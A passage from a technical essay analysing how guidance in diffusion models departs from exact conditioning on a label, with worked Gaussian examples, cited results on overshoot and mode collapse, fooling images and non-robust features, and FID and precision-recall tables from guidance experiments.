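$$x_s = s\,x + \sqrt{1-s^2}\;\xi$$

At $s=0$ only noise remains, and at $s=1$ the output is clean. Let $p_s$ be the density of the noisy outputs at level $s$. The gradient $\nabla \log p_s(x_s)$ that the sampler follows is called the *score function*. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with a labeler's score.) Tweedie's formula ties it to a forecast of the clean output:

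$$\nabla \log p_s(x_s) = \frac{s\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_s] - x_s}{1-s^2}$$

A network that has learned the score function can therefore estimate the average of all the clean outputs that could have produced a given noisy one.

In terms of these forecasts, classifier-free guidance aims the sampler at

$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_s] + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_s, y=t] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_s]\big)$$

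Suppose the forecasts put an essay's polish at 0.2 without the label and 0.6 with it. At $\gamma = 1$ the sampler aims for 0.6. At $\gamma = 5$ it aims for 2.2, although neither forecast came near that. It then takes a small step in the direction

$$\frac{dx_s}{ds} = \frac{\hat{x} - s\,x_s}{1-s^2}$$

and repeats the procedure with a slightly larger $s$ until the output is clean. This deterministic sampler, known as DDIM, always turns the same starting noise into the same output. A stochastic one, DDPM, adds fresh noise at every step. With exact score functions and small steps, both produce the same distribution at $\gamma = 1$.

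### The tilted distribution at large γ

Increasing $\gamma$ magnifies every difference in how likely outputs are to earn the label. If one output is twice as likely as another to earn it, raising the label's likelihood to the power $\gamma$ multiplies their relative odds by $2^\gamma$, which is about 1,000 at $\gamma = 10$. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, only the outputs most likely to earn the label keep any probability, and tied outputs split it in proportion to their base probabilities. In the essay collection, the share of well-argued essays rises from 62% at $\gamma = 2$ to 96% at $\gamma = 5$.

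For a numerical rating with Gaussian noise, the tilt has a simple interpretation. Let the label be $y = m(x) + \varepsilon$, where $m(x)$ is what the labeler would report without noise and $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$p(y=t \mid x)^\gamma \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{(t-m(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-m(x))^2}{2\,(\sigma^2/\gamma)}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the likelihood for a labeler whose noise has variance $\sigma^2/\gamma$, so tilting by $\gamma$ is the same as conditioning exactly while assuming the rating is $\gamma$ times as precise as it really is. The conditional-mean formula still applies, with $\sigma^2/\gamma$ in place of $\sigma^2$.

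With the earlier labeler that scores only polish, a request for +2 gave averages of 1.8 in polish and 1.2 in quality. Raising $\gamma$ to 4 increases them to 2.1 and 1.4, and no value of $\gamma$ takes them above 2.2 and 1.5. A very large $\gamma$ treats the high rating as if luck had played no part in it, but the rating still measures only polish, so the ratio of the averages stays at three to two. As $\gamma$ grows without bound, the standard deviation of polish falls from 0.44 to zero, while that of quality falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, so the user gets essays that are equally polished but vary in quality almost as much as before.

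The ceiling exists because the user asked for a particular number, and too much polish makes that number less likely. A tag such as "high" may have no such ceiling. If the chance of the tag keeps rising with polish, its likelihood has no peak at any finite value, and the tilted distribution keeps shifting toward more polish as $\gamma$ grows. The shift is slow because the base distribution contains few extremely polished essays.

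### Adding noise and tilting do not commute

To sample from the tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler would have to follow the score functions of that distribution with noise added. At level $s$, its density is proportional to

$$p_s(x_s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y=t \mid x)^\gamma \,\big|\, x_s\big]$$

Guidance follows the gradient of a different function:

$$p_s(x_s)\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y=t \mid x)\,\big|\, x_s\big]\Big)^{\gamma}$$

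The first expression averages the powers, and the second takes the power of the average. They agree at $\gamma = 1$ and at $s = 1$, where no noise is left to average over, but generally not elsewhere. For a noisy image that is equally likely to become one certain to get the label or one certain not to, the average of the powers at $\gamma = 10$ is 0.5, while the power of the average is about 0.001. Guidance therefore steers away from ambiguous noisy images much harder than the tilted distribution requires. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits Du and colleagues (2023) with first observing the mismatch.

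Bradley and Nakkiran measured its size in a case they could solve exactly. The label $c$ is standard normal, and the output equals $c$ plus standard normal noise. From the output's side, this is a Gaussian-noise label: $c$ equals half of $x$ plus noise of variance ½. When the user requests $c = 0$, all the distributions center on zero, but their variances differ:

| γ | Tilted: $2/(\gamma+1)$ | Guided, stochastic: $(2-2^{2-2\gamma})/(2\gamma-1)$ | Guided, deterministic: $2^{1-\gamma}$ |
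|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The paper's text describes the stochastic variance as about twice the tilted variance at large $\gamma$, but its formulas make it about half. Each spread in the table corresponds to a different assumed level of label noise. At $\gamma = 10$, the tilt divides the label's noise variance by 10. It would have to divide it by about 18 to match the stochastic sampler's spread, and by 1,023 to match the deterministic sampler's.

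Solving the same equations for a nonzero requested label $c$ shows that the deterministic sampler also overshoots. The tilted average is $2\gamma c/(\gamma+1)$, which never exceeds $2c$, the output whose expected label is $c$. The guided average reaches $2c$ at $\gamma = 3$, peaks at about $2.4c$ near $\gamma = 7$, then falls back toward $2c$. A user who asks for a given rating can thus get outputs whose average rating would be about a fifth higher.

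Bradley and Nakkiran's other counterexample shows that guidance can do more than shrink the right distribution. It uses two well-separated Gaussian clusters to represent two classes, so tilting leaves the requested class almost unchanged. When they ran the samplers with exact forecasts, both shifted the average away from the class's center, and the deterministic sampler produced a lopsided, non-Gaussian distribution.

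They also explain why the stochastic sampler comes closer. In the limit of small steps, it alternates a deterministic step for the exact conditional distribution with one step of Langevin dynamics, which moves along a gradient and adds noise. Many Langevin steps at one noise level would sample from the tilted density at that level, with a strength of $2\gamma - 1$ rather than $\gamma$, but guidance takes only one before the noise level changes. In the table's example, where $\gamma = 10$, a tilt of strength 19 has variance 0.10, close to the 0.11 that stochastic guidance produces.

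### Samples at the far edge of the class

The mismatch is clearest when the label is equally likely for every output in the requested class. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) studies two equally common classes that never overlap, the requested one on the interval $[\alpha_1, \alpha_2]$ and the other on its mirror image $[-\alpha_2, -\alpha_1]$. Every point in the requested class has a label likelihood of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power, so the tilted distribution is the same for every $\gamma$. The guided samples still crowd toward $\alpha_2$, the end farthest from the other class.

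Their rearrangement of the guided step shows why:

$$\frac{dx_s}{ds} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_s, y] - s\,x_s}{1-s^2} + (\gamma-1)\,P(\text{other class} \mid x_s)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_s, y] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_s, \text{other}]}{1-s^2}$$

The first term is ordinary conditional sampling. The second pushes the sample away from the other class, in proportion to the probability that the noisy sample belongs to that class. Noise can make a sample's class uncertain even though clean examples are never ambiguous. When $\gamma$ is large, even a small probability of the other class produces a strong push, which fades only when that probability falls to about $1/\gamma$. By then the sample has moved past the whole target class. As the noise clears, the first term pulls it back, but it reaches the nearest edge of the class too late to move farther in, so it ends up close to that edge.

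Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the distance from the edge shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln \gamma}$, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. The proof's formal conditions hold only when $\gamma$ exceeds roughly $10^{4{,}000}$, a threshold they did not try to lower. For practical settings, the evidence is their simulation with two unit squares centered at −2 and +2, in which the samples visibly gathered on the far side as guidance increased.

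Classes with no edge let the samples travel indefinitely. In another of their examples, the classes are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centered at −1 and +1. When the user requests the class at +1, the guided step reduces to

$$\frac{dx_s}{ds} = \gamma - (\gamma-1)\tanh(s\,x_s)$$

The table compares the peak of the tilted density with the median guided sample, which comes from integrating this equation numerically from the median of the starting noise. The values are illustrative calculations, in the units of the data.

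| γ | Tilted density peaks at | Median guided sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 101 | 2.5 | 10.2 |

The gap is already substantial at $\gamma = 5$. At $\gamma = 101$, according to the informal statement of their theorem, nearly all samples lie above $\sqrt{\gamma-1} = 10$, which agrees with the numerical result. The bound they prove is weaker, $\sqrt{\gamma}/4$ or about 2.5, and does not by itself show that guided samples lie away from the tilted peak.

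A sample at 10.2 lies more than nine standard deviations above the center of its class, farther out than all but fewer than one in $10^{19}$ ordinary members. Exact conditioning on a label that half the data carry could at most double an output's probability, but that limit no longer holds once $\gamma$ is large.

The extra distance also barely raises the classifier's probability for the requested class, which is already 99.3% at the tilted peak of 2.5 and falls short of 1 by about one part in a billion at 10.2. In *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove for mixtures of Gaussians that guidance can only raise this probability, provided the directions from a common center to the class centers are nearly unrelated. They also prove that stronger guidance always lowers the differential entropy (a measure of spread) of the deterministic sampler's output.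 In the two-Gaussian case, the middle 95% of samples spans about 4 units at $\gamma = 1$ and about 2 at $\gamma = 101$. The samples become more alike as they move outward, and a classifier's confidence can't be used to detect that they have gone too far.

### When the forecasts contain errors

All of these results assume perfect forecasts. Real networks make their largest errors where training examples were rare, and the overshoot takes samples into those regions. Chidambaram and colleagues construct an example with classes on $[1,2]$ and $[-2,-1]$, where the estimated score functions are exact up to a distant point $R$ and slightly wrong beyond it. The average error can be arbitrarily small because noisy training data almost never reach $R$. But beyond $R$ the errors cancel the pull back toward the class, so a strongly guided sample that overshoots to $R$ stops there, outside the support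 of the data.

The theorem shows that for any average error, however small, some pattern of error of that size has this effect under strong enough guidance, though not necessarily every pattern. The construction again requires extremely strong guidance, because the stopping point is $\ln(\gamma-1)/32$, which passes the edge of the class only when $\gamma$ exceeds about $6 \times 10^{27}$. The mechanism still carries over to practice, since a network can have excellent average accuracy and be unreliable in the regions where guidance sends samples.

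Chidambaram and colleagues looked for the overshoot in trained image models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they treated one digit as the requested class and the other nine as the other class, then tracked samples along the line between the two class averages. Strong guidance produced the predicted swing outward and back. The best-looking digits came at $\gamma = 4$, the largest tested strength without a marked swing. On ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, samples guided toward "tiger" kept moving away from the other classes without swinging back, even at $\gamma = 25$, as in the Gaussian example, and more of their pixel values fell outside the valid range. The images looked best at $\gamma = 5$, the largest tested strength without invalid pixels. Chidambaram and colleagues judged all these images by eye and compared only a few strengths, so the experiments are better evidence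 for the account of how samples move than for any rule for choosing $\gamma$.

### Features multiplied by γ

In the two-Gaussian example the push fades once a sample clearly belongs to the requested class, because the unconditional forecast then agrees with the conditional one. Pfrommer and colleagues doubt that real unconditional models are so accurate, since their samples look much worse than conditional ones. They therefore represent the unconditional distribution by a single Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The conditional distribution is a mixture of clusters with means $\mu_k$, weights $\pi_k$ and the same covariance, all equally far from $\bar\mu$ when distance is measured relative to $\Sigma$. For $n$ features, the deterministic guided sampler then produces exactly

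$$p_\gamma^{\text{guided}}(x) = W(x)\,\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(x;\; \bar\mu + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar\mu),\; \gamma\Sigma\big)$$

$$W(x) = \gamma^{n/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\big\|z(x)\big\|^2\right)$$

where $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to $x$, again measured relative to $\Sigma$. The sum magnifies features: it multiplies every difference between a cluster and the unconditional average by $\gamma$. The weight $W$ favors outputs whose starting noise was close to zero, so samples also gather around the single output that grows from no noise at all. Researchers call such gathering mode collapse.

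Pfrommer and colleagues prove that $W$ never collapses to anything narrower than a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, however large $\gamma$ becomes, but the magnification has no such limit in their model.

With only one cluster, the weight exactly cancels the extra spread, and guidance just moves the cluster outward. Suppose the cluster is highly rated essays that average 1.8 in polish and 1.2 in quality, with the unconditional average at zero. At $\gamma = 3$ the averages become 5.4 and 3.6. The gap between polish and quality triples, which is strength 1 of the claim. As with exact conditioning, the gap would favor quality if quality had started farther from the unconditional average than polish.

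Average quality falls further if polish eventually harms the prose. Under the earlier curve $q = p - p^2/6$, with the cluster as varied in polish as the base distribution, average quality is 1.2 standard deviations above the base at $\gamma = 1$ and 1.4 above at $\gamma = 2$. It drops to 0.5 above at $\gamma = 3$ and 1.4 below at $\gamma = 4$. In this model, a guidance strength of 3 produces an average polish of 5.4 from an ordinary request. Under exact conditioning, that average required a score that one essay in a billion reaches.

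Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that equal covariances are unrealistic, because unconditional outputs should vary more than conditional ones. They cite work that drops this assumption for purely Gaussian models, including *Towards understanding the mechanisms of classifier-free guidance*, by Li, Wang and Qu. Pfrommer and colleagues summarize that guidance in these models shifts the average toward the class average, amplifies directions specific to the class and suppresses directions shared with the unconditional distribution.

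A short calculation shows how strong such effects can be. Along an axis where the unconditional variance is $v_0$ and the conditional variance is $v_1$, with the noise independent across axes, the deterministic sampler's output has variance

$$v_0\left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Spread grows exponentially in $\gamma$ along axes where the class varies more than the base, and shrinks exponentially along axes where it varies less. Among essays with a given rating, the variance of polish was 0.19 of its base value. If polish were such an axis, $\gamma = 3$ would reduce that fraction to 0.007. The essays become most alike in the feature that best predicts the label.

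To test their model, Pfrommer and colleagues generated 10,000 images per prompt or class at each of several guidance strengths up to $\gamma = 12$. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein and two smaller models they had trained on ImageNet. They clustered the images by the models' internal representation, then measured movement along the line from the unconditional average to each cluster's average at $\gamma = 12$. Stronger guidance moved the images along this line but not along random perpendicular ones. Some movement along the line was bound to appear, because it was defined to point toward the $\gamma = 12$ average. The distributions also became skewed back toward the center, as the weight $W$ predicts, which is more independent evidence for the model.

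They tested the collapse with prompts that produced two kinds of image about equally often at $\gamma = 1$, such as an animal facing left or right. They used a version of the zero-noise image, adjusted to avoid artifacts, to predict which kind would take over. A vision-language model then sorted the results from 512 starting noises. For the five prompts they highlight, the predicted kind became more common as $\gamma$ rose, but the other kind still appeared even at $\gamma = 12$. These prompts had the largest increases among 29 that had passed an initial screening, so they illustrate the effect but are a poor measure of its usual size.

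### From class labels to quality labels

None of these models contains a variable for true quality. They concern labels such as "tiger" or "digit 0", where moving away from other classes at least makes the label more certain. With a quality label, the other class is everything without the top rating, so guidance pushes the output away from ordinary work, even though the work that differs most from the ordinary is not necessarily the best.

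Suppose that essays rated 10 have polish spread evenly between 2 and 4, that all others fall between −4 and −2, and that true quality again follows $p - p^2/6$. The best essays have a polish of 3. Exact conditioning gives an average quality of 1.44, and so does the tilted distribution at any $\gamma$, because every essay in the upper group is certain to be rated 10. Guidance strong enough to push the samples to the upper edge of that group would raise polish to 4 and lower quality to 1.33. The loss is small, but it occurs even though no labeler prefers the more polished essays within the group.

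The extrapolation also does nothing for a trait that highly rated and ordinary work share. If both kinds of essay cite their evidence equally well, the difference between the two forecasts for citations is zero at every $\gamma$. Stronger guidance therefore won't improve citations, even if the user cares a great deal about them.

Quality labels differ from object classes in three ways that change how far guidance moves the output. Ratings overlap, since an essay that got a 9 could easily have got a 10. The forecasts for "10" and for all essays may therefore be close together, which weakens the push at a given $\gamma$. Rarity has the opposite effect. If 6% of essays have a 10, the odds against a noisy essay belonging to that group start at about 16 to 1 rather than even, so the essay must move further before it clearly belongs there and the push fades. Ratings also lie roughly along a line,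 and Wu and colleagues warn that when three classes have centers in a line, the effect of guidance on classification confidence changes abruptly at a certain strength.

The form of the request matters too. In the Gaussian cases, a numerical target keeps even a heavily guided sample near the requested value, apart from a modest overshoot. A top category with no upper boundary lets the sample move outward roughly as $\sqrt{\gamma}$ if the unconditional model knows the classes well, and in direct proportion to $\gamma$ if it is as coarse as Pfrommer and colleagues assume. With a class centered at 1 and an unconditional average of 0, guidance at $\gamma = 10$ gives a typical sample of 3.6 in the accurate case and 10 in the coarse one. The quality of the unconditional model, which the user never asked for anything, can therefore matter as much as the labeler. (Changed guidance rules take advantage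 of this.)

Language models add no Gaussian noise, so the proofs about edges do not apply to guided text, but a similar mismatch remains. Guidance tilts the probabilities of each next word by how much that word raises the chance of the label, then rescales them to sum to one. Over a whole essay, the tilts multiply to exactly $p(y=t \mid x)^\gamma$, but the rescaling factors depend on the words already written and do not cancel. Word-by-word guidance therefore samples from the tilted distribution only in special cases, and experiments are needed to measure how far the two differ in practice.

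## Experiments that optimize images and text to satisfy a classifier

Methods for finding an input that a classifier assigns to a chosen class differ in what else they require of the input. Some allow any arrangement of pixels. Others generate the image with a diffusion model and use the classifier only to adjust each step. Most of these classifiers recognize objects rather than rate quality, so true quality here means whether a person would see the named object in the image.

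### Searching over pixels

The simplest search starts from a real image and changes its pixels slightly until the classifier's label changes. The result is called an adversarial example. In an early case, an imperceptible change to a picture of a lion led a network to classify it as a library.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to maximize a network's confidence in a class without having to start from a real image. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, altered one at random, and stored the altered image in place of the previous best for any class where it scored higher. They tested a digit recognizer with an error rate of 0.94% and AlexNet, a well-known network of the time that sorted photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes and got 42.6% of them wrong on its first guess.

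When the evolutionary algorithm could set every pixel independently, it needed fewer than 50 generations to produce static-like images that the digit network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%.

Nguyen and colleagues then restricted the search to regular patterns. A small network computed each pixel's color from its coordinates, which favors symmetry and repetition, and evolution altered that network instead of the pixels. Median confidence on AlexNet rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. People would still not have guessed the labels from the images, but once told a label, they could often see where the score came from. The "baseball" had red stitching on white,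 the "remote control" had a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. The water is a correlate of the label because it often appears in photographs of starfish but is not part of the animal.

Many of these images repeated one element many times. To test whether the repetition raised the score or was only a by-product of how the images were generated, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies. In many images, the confidence dropped slightly. So adding more of a predictive feature could raise the score even when an image already contained more of it than natural images do. This result fits strength 1 of the claim but cannot support strength 3, because the search began with images that depicted nothing and so had no quality to lose.

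Evolution exploited some features that were specific to one network. A second AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, assigned the same class as the first to about 64% of the fooling images, but both networks were more than 99% confident for only 6%. GoogLeNet, which has a different design, assigned the same class as AlexNet to about a fifth. When the scores of three networks were averaged, evolution still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

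Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by giving the fooling images their own class, training a new network on the enlarged data, and running evolution again. After 15 rounds, the digit networks were as easy to fool as before. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence in the evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, which people had made with the same drawing method, into the new class. It had apparently learned to detect the drawing method, which is easier than learning what each object looks like.

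Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a classifier learns only $p(y \mid x)$, and therefore only the boundaries between classes. The region it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the region containing photographs of starfish, and its confidence can be highest far from both the class boundary and any photograph. A model that also learned $p(x)$ could discount such images as improbable. In 2014 no generative model could handle images as large as ImageNet's, but diffusion models later could. Exact conditioning on a label includes the factor $p(x)$, which the classifier lacks.

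### The labeler's weights and the data's spread

To see how much that factor changes, suppose a labeler scores images as $s = a \cdot f$, where $f$ holds two independent features and $a$ holds their weights. Polish has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 across images. A faint pixel pattern has a weight of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

Suppose someone wants to raise the score by $t$. A free search looks for the smallest change $\delta$, measured by $\delta^\top\delta$. Conditioning favors the most probable change, and for Gaussian features that means the smallest $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. The solutions are

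$$\delta_{\text{free}} = \frac{t}{a^\top a}\;a \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{cond}} = \frac{t}{a^\top \Sigma a}\;\Sigma a$$

Free search moves along the labeler's weights $a$, while conditioning moves along $\Sigma a$, as in the Gaussian formula for exact conditioning. Noise in the label shortens the conditioning step but doesn't change its direction. Here $a = (0.8,\ 5)$ and $\Sigma a = (0.8,\ 0.0005)$. For every 0.8 increase in polish, conditioning moves the pattern by 0.0005, or 0.05 standard deviations, while free search moves it by 5, or 500 standard deviations. The table shows the changes each makes to raise the score by 2.

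| | Change in polish | Change in the pattern | Share of the gain due to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | 0.06 SD | 39 SD | 97.5% |
| Conditioning | 2.5 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.4% |

A shift of 39 standard deviations lowers the Gaussian density by a factor of about $e^{760}$, compared with about 22 for a shift of 2.5. The free search does not penalize this drop in density. Conditioning therefore exaggerates traits that vary in the data and predict the score, while free search finds directions in which the data hardly vary.

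The contrast depends on the units in which the free search measures distance. If it measured each feature in standard deviations, the effective weights would be 0.8 and 0.05, and the two methods would agree. Pixel distance doesn't scale features this way, and training a classifier does little to keep $a$ small in directions where the training data have almost no variation.

Everything between these two extremes also fits the scheme. A search that maximizes $a \cdot \delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top R\,\delta$, where the matrix $R$ penalizes unusual changes, moves along $R^{-1}a$. If $R = \Sigma^{-1}$, the search moves along $\Sigma a$, as conditioning does. If $R$ is the identity matrix, the penalty depends only on the size of the change, so it shortens the step but leaves it pointing along $a$.

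### Predictive features that people cannot see

In the example, the pattern's weight is mostly an accident, because a feature with such a small spread and a weight of 5 has little effect on the score in ordinary data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the directions adversarial examples exploit are instead *non-robust features*, patterns in the data that are highly predictive of the class but brittle and incomprehensible to people.

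*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the rebuilt training sets that provided their evidence. One set kept only the robust features of each image. For another, they altered each image until a classifier gave it a new label, then used that label for training. When they chose the new labels at random, only the non-robust features predicted them, and the labels would look wrong to a person. Networks trained on either set still generalized to ordinary images, and ordinary training on the robust set gave some resistance to adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), the experiments showed that non-robust features can account for much, if not all, of the accuracy that networks reach on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9.

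This matters for conditioning because $\Sigma a$ does not exclude a feature just because it is invisible. If the pixel pattern had a weight of 80 instead of 5, its weight times its spread would be 0.8, the same as for polish, and conditioning would move both by the same number of standard deviations. For the pattern, that is a change of 0.008, which nobody would notice. A conditional generator should thus reproduce predictive non-robust features and exaggerate them as measured in standard deviations, but only on the small scale at which they occur in the data, a limit that free search does not have.

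Later papers dispute how many adversarial examples the theory explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with visible ones from those that are artifacts of the dataset. If a faint texture always accompanies fur, conditioning on "dog" will bring in the texture as well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. If they were, one would expect a network to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", use no feature of the data and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of network weights. Exact conditioning would seldom produce such an example if it lies where the base distribution has almost no outputs.

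Adversarial training also changes $a$ itself, by showing a network slightly altered images and penalizing it when its answer changes. In the original example, with the pattern's weight at 5, an alteration of size 0.1 along the pattern moves the score by 0.5, ten times the pattern's usual contribution. The same alteration along polish moves the score by 0.08, a tenth of polish's usual contribution. The training therefore strongly favors dropping the pattern, which would leave $a$ pointing almost the same way as $\Sigma a$. It also removes brittle features that do predict the class.

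In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the class score of an adversarially trained classifier and obtained recognizable images of the class without a separate generator. Maximizing a class score therefore need not produce unrecognizable fooling images, and the outcome depends largely on which features the classifier uses.

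### Feature visualization

Feature visualization is a method for studying what a network has learned. It uses gradient ascent on an image's pixels to increase the activation of a class or internal unit, usually with a penalty that keeps the image plausible. It differs from the search for fooling images mostly in the penalty and the purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment of this type. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class probability until it reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognizable. When they added a penalty on size, the images became more recognizable and the confidence fell slightly. The earlier experiment also used such a penalty and produced dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with the same part repeated across the picture. The penalty could not have turned the search toward recognizable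 features in a linear labeler. But real networks are not linear, and a smaller change keeps the image closer to the region where training shaped the network's response.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert surveyed stronger restraints in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Some penalize the fine, high-frequency patterns that gradient ascent tends to produce. Some require the activation to persist when the image is slightly shifted or rotated, and others use a learned model of natural images. All of them discourage movement in directions where real images vary little, which brings $R$ closer to $\Sigma^{-1}$. In the two-feature example, $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the pattern a penalty of 10,000 ($1/0.01^2$). A penalty of 1,000 would let the pattern move half a standard deviation for every 0.8 that polish moves, which is ten times as far as under conditioning but a thousandth as far as without restraint.

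Olah and colleagues noted that stronger restraint makes a network harder to study. When a picture made with a learned model of images looks realistic, it is hard to tell which parts come from the network and which from the image model. Conditional generation has the same ambiguity. A realistic essay rated 10 does not show which features the labeler rewarded, because the generator also fills in everything else that usually accompanies them.

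In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) replaced hand-made penalties with a diffusion model. They guide the diffusion process to optimize an objective derived from a classifier, then use the images to visualize neurons, compare classifiers and look for failures caused by spurious features. The method is a form of feature visualization, but it works much like classifier guidance.

### Guidance with a classifier

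*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) made classifier guidance work on ImageNet. The objective is the tilted distribution. A diffusion model takes each step by drawing a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{step}}$. Multiplying that Gaussian by the classifier's probability gives a distribution that is hard to sample from exactly. But over one small step the logarithm of the probability is nearly a straight line with gradient $g$. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a linear function is a Gaussian with the same spread and a shifted mean, so the sampler draws from

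$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \gamma\,\Sigma_{\text{step}}\,g,\;\; \Sigma_{\text{step}}\big)$$

The shift resembles $\Sigma a$, but $\Sigma_{\text{step}}$ is the covariance of a single denoising step, not of the data. The data's covariance enters through $\mu$, which the diffusion model recomputes at every step and which pulls the image back toward images that are likely under the model.

The classifier has to work on half-finished images, so it is trained on images with the same noise as the sampler's. This training also makes guidance less like an adversarial attack, provided that the classifier is close to ideal. In the two-feature example, the pattern has a spread of only 0.01. Halfway through sampling, when signal and noise have equal weight, the noise hides the pattern so well that an ideal classifier can learn almost nothing from it. The classifier's gradient is then about 800 times as large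 along polish as along the pattern, whereas the labeler's gradient on clean images is six times as large along the pattern as along polish. The classifier's gradient becomes larger along the pattern only near the end of sampling, when the noise has shrunk to about 2% of polish's spread.

A guidance scale of 1 should have given exact conditioning with a diffusion model trained without class labels. At that scale, the classifier assigned the desired classes probabilities of around 50%, but the images did not look like those classes. At larger scales, the probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the images did match. Pictures of corgis that were unconvincing at a scale of 1 looked much more like the breed at a scale of 10.

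The paper measured its results with Fréchet Inception distance (FID), Inception score, precision and recall. FID compares the distributions of generated and real images in the internal representation of an image classifier, and lower is better. The Inception score is higher when such a classifier can label the generated images well. Precision measures fidelity as the fraction of generated images that fall in the region of real ones, and recall measures diversity as the fraction of real images that fall in the region of generated ones. A model trained with class labels already conditions on the label once, so guiding it with a scale of 1 corresponds to $\gamma = 2$.

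| Diffusion model | Classifier scale | Intended γ | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | none | 1 | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
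| With class labels | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Two rows aim at exact conditioning and should describe the same distribution. However, the model that had learned $p(x \mid y)$ directly has an FID of 10.94, while the one steered by a separate classifier has an FID of 33.03, which means its samples were much further from the real images. The formula for $\gamma = 1$ therefore doesn't guarantee what a sampler will do.

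Precision rises with guidance throughout the lower half of the table, and recall falls by nearly half. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) filled in smaller steps for an ordinary classifier. Precision went from 0.70 without guidance to 0.80 at a scale of 1, 0.84 at 2 and 0.86 at 4, while recall went from 0.65 to 0.53, 0.46 and 0.37. The last doubling of the scale gained two points of precision and cost nine points of recall. (With an adversarially trained classifier, both numbers were slightly higher at each of these scales.)

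None of this is evidence for strength 3. FID gets worse at high scales, but it penalizes lost variety as well as bad images, and precision was still rising at the largest scale. The flattening of precision is weak evidence for strength 2, because a measure that cannot exceed 1 must flatten eventually.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised a more basic doubt about these measurements. Each step of classifier guidance follows the gradient of a classifier with respect to the image, so they wrote that the method can be interpreted as "attempting to confuse an image classifier with a gradient-based adversarial ...". FID and the Inception score also rely on an image classifier, so guidance might improve both scores only because it is adversarial toward such classifiers, without improving the pictures.

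"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" tested guidance without a classifier. It trained one diffusion network to make predictions both with and without the label, by hiding the label at random in 10%, 20% or 50% of training cases. It then generated 50,000 images at each of a range of guidance strengths, for images 64 and 128 pixels wide. The paper's guidance strength $w$ equals $\gamma - 1$.

| γ | FID, 64 pixels | Inception score, 64 pixels | FID, 128 pixels | Inception score, 128 pixels |
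|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

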